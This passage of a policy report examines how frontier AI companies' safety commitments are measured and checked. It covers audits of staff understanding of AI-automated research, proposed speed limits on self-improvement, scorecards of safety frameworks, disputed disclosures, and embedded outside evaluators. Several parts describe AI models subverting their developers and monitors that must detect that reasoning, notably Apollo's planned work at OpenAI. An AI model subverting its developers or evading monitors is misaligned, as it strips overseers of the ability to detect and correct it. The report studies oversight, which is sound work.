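Larkfield now knows that 5.6% of its AI-written changes contain serious defects, but it doesn't know whether that rate should make it stop anything. Its older limit of 5 defects per 100 reviewed changes was a guess and doesn't cover changes that nobody reviewed. The company could compare the figure with the rate for code that people write, but a rate that is tolerable when people write 10,000 changes may be intolerable when agents write 100,000.

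Chan and colleagues describe combinations that would be worrying, such as a growing role for AI in major decisions together with more defects in its work, but they don't propose limits for their measures. *Comprehension Audits* found that the figures Anthropic and OpenAI publish have no limits either.

Setting a limit is hard partly because progress may not speed up steadily as more research is automated. Suppose AI can do 19 of the 20 steps in Larkfield's research, but people still have to choose which problems to work on. Research can go only as fast as those people do. When AI learns the last step, the share of automated steps rises only from 95% to 100%, but progress could become much faster. A limit of 97% would give no useful warning, because Larkfield wouldn't cross it until AI had learned that last step.

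A precise limit may also be based on the wrong measure. *Comprehension Audits* cites a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Some of the 25 doubted that anyone could define good red lines for it. One said that the "more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger.

These are good reasons not to let one number halt a company's research automatically, but they don't justify having no limits. Larkfield could commit to investigating when the share of unreviewed changes passes 25%, and to keeping its agents from starting new kinds of work until it publishes the result. If 25% turned out to be too low, Larkfield would waste some staff time.

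### Testing whether people understand the work

*Comprehension Audits*, from October 2026, proposes that independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it. If those people can't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on that research, including internal use, until they can.

The work might be a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains models. Auditors study it before meeting the team, and they give the team little notice so that nobody has time to prepare answers. The meeting might last up to ninety minutes. Staff can use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions.

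Suppose Larkfield's agents recommended removing some documents from the training data, the team agreed, and an auditor asked why. A good answer would explain what was wrong with the documents, what else the team considered and what might have gone wrong. It would not be enough to say that the agent suggested it and the test score went up.

By the time it approves the work, the team needs to thoroughly understand the design, the code and the reasons for its decisions, and to know the results well. It doesn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does internally, because nobody in the field can fully do that. No one person has to know everything, as long as someone on the team can answer each important question.

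The team can pass, pass with conditions or fail, and one critical gap in its knowledge means it fails. After repeated failures, a department would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. The company may not punish individuals for a failed audit. A team can appeal, but the restrictions remain in place during the appeal.

Auditors would check only a sample of the work. If teams would fail a quarter of all audits, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If teams would fail only 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance, and 17 would find no failures about 42% of the time. The audits are therefore much better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than an occasional one, unless auditors also pick work that looks suspicious.

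#### Evidence from open-source projects

Part of the case for the audits is that people already seem to read less of what AI produces. *Comprehension Audits* quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

The paper also analyses code changes from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. It compares early 2024 with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026, and covers between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. By the end of that period, 17% of changes contained traces of AI use. This is a minimum, because many people who use AI leave no traces. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024.

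People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, the same share as before. The share for changes with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this difference. For accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The fall was smaller among projects that were active throughout.

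Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with traces of AI and to 46% for other changes.

This suggests that reviewers pay less attention, but doesn't prove it. If reviewers write as many comments as before and contributors submit 183% more code, comments per line fall to about 35% of the old rate. Whether that is a problem depends on how much scrutiny the extra code needs, and some of it may be repetitive tests that need little. The rate also fell for code without traces of AI, so AI may not be the only cause, although some of that code probably came from AI too. Open-source projects also work differently from a frontier company, which has private code and its own staff.

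#### How far would the audits solve the problem?

With these audits, a company no longer needs to know which defect rate is too high, but an auditor must instead decide which gaps in knowledge are critical. Two auditors might disagree, so the paper proposes a trial in which they grade separately and should agree at least 90% of the time. It estimates that 22 audits would take three months, including about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's. No frontier company has tried this.

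The audits also test understanding, not safety, so a team could pass by perfectly explaining a reckless experiment. The paper acknowledges that the audits can give early warning and slow research down, but can't make automated research safe. Still, a company that fails many of them could hardly claim to have its research under control, and a published failure rate would be a better indicator of oversight than anything companies report now.

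Auditors who depend on a company for money or access may hesitate to fail it. The paper's preferred solution is a law requiring outside audits by auditors the company doesn't choose. Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but neither has agreed to let them test what staff understand.

### Speed limits on self-improvement

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed limiting the speed of self-improvement, which would not involve measuring automation. He suggested a possible "speed limit" in September as part of international talks, according to Singh (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. On 30 November, Amodei included speed limits among five principles for American legislation.

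Under this proposal, a company that had built a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it in research to improve future models. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, an agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. The limit is aimed at AI that builds its successors without people. Mathur reports that Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

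If Larkfield finished such a model on 1 March, the company could not use it for this kind of research until 30 April at the earliest, or 30 May under the longer wait. The rule applies whether AI does 30% or 90% of the research, so nobody has to agree on the percentage or prove that the model is dangerous. But someone must decide whether a model is "significantly" more capable and which research counts as safety work. For example, a tool that finds errors in training code might make the next model both safer and more powerful.

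Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds this almost laughably short and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If, as he supposes, AI needs six more generations to reach a level he considers critical, six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and six 90-day waits about 18 months. Both totals probably overstate the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

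Häggström is right that 14 days would barely slow anything down. Amodei presents the measure as a small experiment, and it could at least show whether a company can keep a new model out of some of its research while using the model elsewhere.

Amodei also wants the law to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI notes that he gives no values for these thresholds and would leave a qualified agency to set them. The agency would have better access to data than Larkfield, but it would face the same question and have no better theory of how much is too much.

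Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar describes the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control", which would also need a testable definition.

To enforce a waiting period, a regulator would need records of which models each research project used. These records would be a narrower version of the computing measure that Chan and colleagues propose, and OpenAI's figures on Astra suggest that companies can produce them.

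## Do companies keep these commitments, and who checks?

Developers have published some promised documents late and others not at all, but no authority appears to have penalised a developer for breaking its own framework. Many commitments are too vague for an outsider to show that a company broke them. The people best placed to check either work for the company or examine it on terms it helped set.

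### How the frameworks score as documents

The most detailed comparison of the frameworks' texts is the SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues, first posted in December 2025. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, such as whether a company states how much risk it will accept, names someone to manage that risk, and commits to stopping if its safeguards fall short. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the company doesn't mention the subject, to 100%, if it meets the highest standard, and gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will".

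Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard is deliberately high, because it comes from older industries that have had decades to develop their methods.

Stelling and colleagues also identified the highest-scoring text that any of the twelve companies had written for each criterion. A company that adopted all of these texts would score 54%, three times the median.

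Governance has the widest gap between the median framework, which scores 20%, and the best frameworks combined, which would score 75%. Companies could copy risk officers, board committees and auditors from banking. Risk analysis is harder to copy from anyone, and even the best frameworks combined score only 39% on it.

The 54% shows that some developer was willing to write down each of these commitments, but it is weaker evidence that one company could keep them all. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in capability, and a strict promise is easy to make if a company's models are nowhere near dangerous.

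In some areas, almost every company scored poorly. Nine of the twelve scored zero for looking for risks not yet identified. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable limits on how often its safeguards against misuse may fail. OpenAI did quantify one of its thresholds for self-improvement, which describes a model that delivers a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

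#### What has changed since

Several of these scores are for older versions of the frameworks. Anthropic's is for version 2.2 of its policy, which earned 50% for a commitment to pause that the company has since dropped. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, losing those marks would lower the total by less than one percentage point, so removing a clause that many readers thought was the most important can barely change the overall score.

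Google DeepMind has moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its framework, and OpenAI has added its Frontier Governance Framework. Both xAI and Google DeepMind had already weakened their wording while the study was under way. In February 2025 xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency, but by August it wrote that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind first gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of its threshold for AI research, but later replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes and contrast this with Anthropic, which explained at length why it gave up its pledge.

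### A second scorecard, with a different method

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades companies on conduct as well as documents. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, including test results, whistleblowing policies, lobbying and military work. Seven outside experts gave letter grades, using evidence up to 3 June, and could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones private.

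The table sets the two side by side. A dash means that the assessors did not cover the company.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues: framework | Future of Life Institute: framework | Future of Life Institute: overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| G42 | 24% | – | – |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | – | – |
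| Amazon | 18% | – | – |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| NVIDIA | 16% | – | – |
| Magic | 11% | – | – |
| Naver | 10% | – | – |
| Cohere | 8% | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | – | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | F |

To grade companies' frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's list of indicators but left the scoring to its own expert reviewers. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud avoided an F in this category without having published a framework, largely because the reviewers gave some credit for Chinese regulation. Stelling and colleagues would have had no framework to score for either company. They scored Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind because Meta spells out its threat scenarios, whereas Google DeepMind relies on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

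Both scorecards have a possible conflict of interest. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and discloses this in its study. The Future of Life Institute gives credit for answering its own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. That endorsement is more a policy position than evidence of careful work. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the generally low marks.

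Neither group can see inside the companies, which is the more serious limitation. The institute writes that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A company that promises a lot and does little may therefore score well, while one with excellent private practices will score badly if its policy is thin.

### Late, missing and disputed disclosures

Failure to publish a promised framework is the easiest breach to establish. More than a year after the deadline in the Seoul commitments, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) and Mistral to publish theirs. It describes Z.ai's approach to existential risk as deferring entirely to government guidance, which one reviewer called "complete passivity". No authority had the power to rule on whether either company had broken its commitment.

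xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although, as Stelling and colleagues note, its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. An adviser to the company said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published a card in August. The framework was still a draft when Grok 4 came out. It contained capability thresholds that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded, and xAI removed those thresholds from the final version the next month. It kept some numerical limits on other things.

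Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It explained the delay by saying the first release was experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them. Calling a release experimental could still matter under California's SB 53, which exempts access given mainly for development or evaluation.

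In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI's framework does not define "major deployments", so critics could not cite a clause that the release had broken.

#### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute in February 2026 was the first prominent test of whether SB 53 makes such promises enforceable. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI deployed the model without the safeguards against misaligned behavior that its Preparedness Framework requires at that level, violating both the framework and the law.

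OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant those safeguards to apply only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could. The company said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

No authority appears to have ruled on the complaint. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, but that lawsuit concerns the Hugging Face attack.

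OpenAI may well have meant what it says it meant. But if a company can settle an ambiguity in its own favour after the rating is known, its commitment is much weaker than readers of the framework would have assumed. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53. Until a court decides, vague wording in a framework protects the company that wrote it.

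### What would each kind of checker find?

Larkfield, the invented company, left a failed safeguard test out of its system card. Whether anyone outside the company would find out depends on what kind of checking is done.

A company's safety officer and board may know whether it is keeping its commitments, but companies vary a lot in how much power these people have. Among the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied, only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and it was unclear whether that officer is meant to make decisions or to challenge them. OpenAI and Naver scored 90% for oversight by a board committee, while nine companies scored 10% or less. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI's leaders lose the power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

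Larkfield would probably pass a yearly review of procedure, because it ran the tests its framework required and published the result it had promised, and the framework does not mention failed attempts. Anthropic's review is also limited to procedure. G42 promises annual external audits of compliance, the strongest commitment to outside auditing in the study, but these would also miss problems like unreported failed attempts if the framework did not require companies to report them.

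An outside reviewer who reads Larkfield's private risk analysis would find the failed test only if Larkfield had included it. The main attraction of embedding an evaluator in the company is that the evaluator could find the failure in the test records or hear about it from an engineer.

### What happened to the pledges on embedded evaluators?

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

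Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, however, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the negotiations. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

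Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was only redacting confidential information, as usual, and was not seeking approval over whole reports.

#### Anthropic

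Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

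Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the embedded team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

These terms go well beyond the 2025 frameworks, on which all twelve companies scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. But the terms apply only to the top of three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

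SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards. That gives an evaluator a reason to be agreeable while the company can block its report. The terms are also weaker than Anthropic's policy for compulsory external reviews, which lets reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential.

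Anthropic named Faculty, the consultancy Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for Faculty's work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that some evaluators have signed an open letter opposing such commercial ties. According to Clubic, Anthropic requires evaluators to be financially and operationally independent. Faculty does not appear to meet that requirement. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding, access and reporting remain unsettled.

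The company compares embedding to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. National banks in the United States pay fees that fund much of their own supervision, so the power to appoint and dismiss examiners may matter more than who funds them.

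#### OpenAI

In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

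Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the effect on other staff could be the same either way. An evaluator who relies on conversations with employees needs those employees to feel safe talking to them.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six. The team will check whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, which would be very hard for anyone outside to examine. It will also test whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether tough tests provoke subversion, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

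OpenAI says the programme meets the company's commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, but he welcomes the choice of assessors and hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to what Altman promised.

### Who chooses, who pays and what follows

| Kind of checking | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the company can hold back | After a bad finding |
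|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal officers and boards | Mostly the company; an outside trust appoints some of Anthropic's directors | The company | From the public, anything it has not promised to publish | Leaders or the board can stop a release, or accept the risk |
| Anthropic's yearly review of procedure | Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic, which commissions it | The whole review | No fixed consequence |
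| Compulsory review of an Anthropic Risk Report | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Unclear, but reviewers can have no financial interest in Anthropic | Little from reviewers; confidential details from the public | Reviewers can publish their disagreement |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Probably METR's own funders | Customer data, legal material and model architecture; narrow redactions | METR can publish it and dispute redactions |
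| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Still under negotiation in October | Unclear |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Confidential information, including evidence | Apollo can publish it and explain how redactions affect it |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The company | Probably the company | Unclear | No legal penalty |
| California's attorney general | Voters | Taxpayers | Redacted material from the public | A lawsuit, with fines of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 |

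None of the evaluators can make a company stop. If METR found that Anthropic was running a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, it could say so publicly, but Anthropic could keep running the model. Publicity puts some pressure on a company like Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares when METR published in November, but much less on one that already accepts a poor reputation for safety.

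Funding is also a problem for small evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model. A nonprofit that refuses payment from AI companies has to find donors, while one that accepts it may hesitate to criticise its largest customer.

State authorities have powers that evaluators lack, but so far they know much less than evaluators do. Singer and colleagues call the approach behind SB 53 "trust but verify", and write that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI. For now the approach relies mainly on trust, because most of the verification has yet to begin. The independent auditors that Illinois requires do not start until 2028, so nobody can yet judge how independent they will be of the companies they audit.

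The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into the whole industry, according to Tom's Guide. Unlike an embedded evaluator, the commission can compel a company to hand over documents, and the company can't end the investigation by declining to renew a contract.
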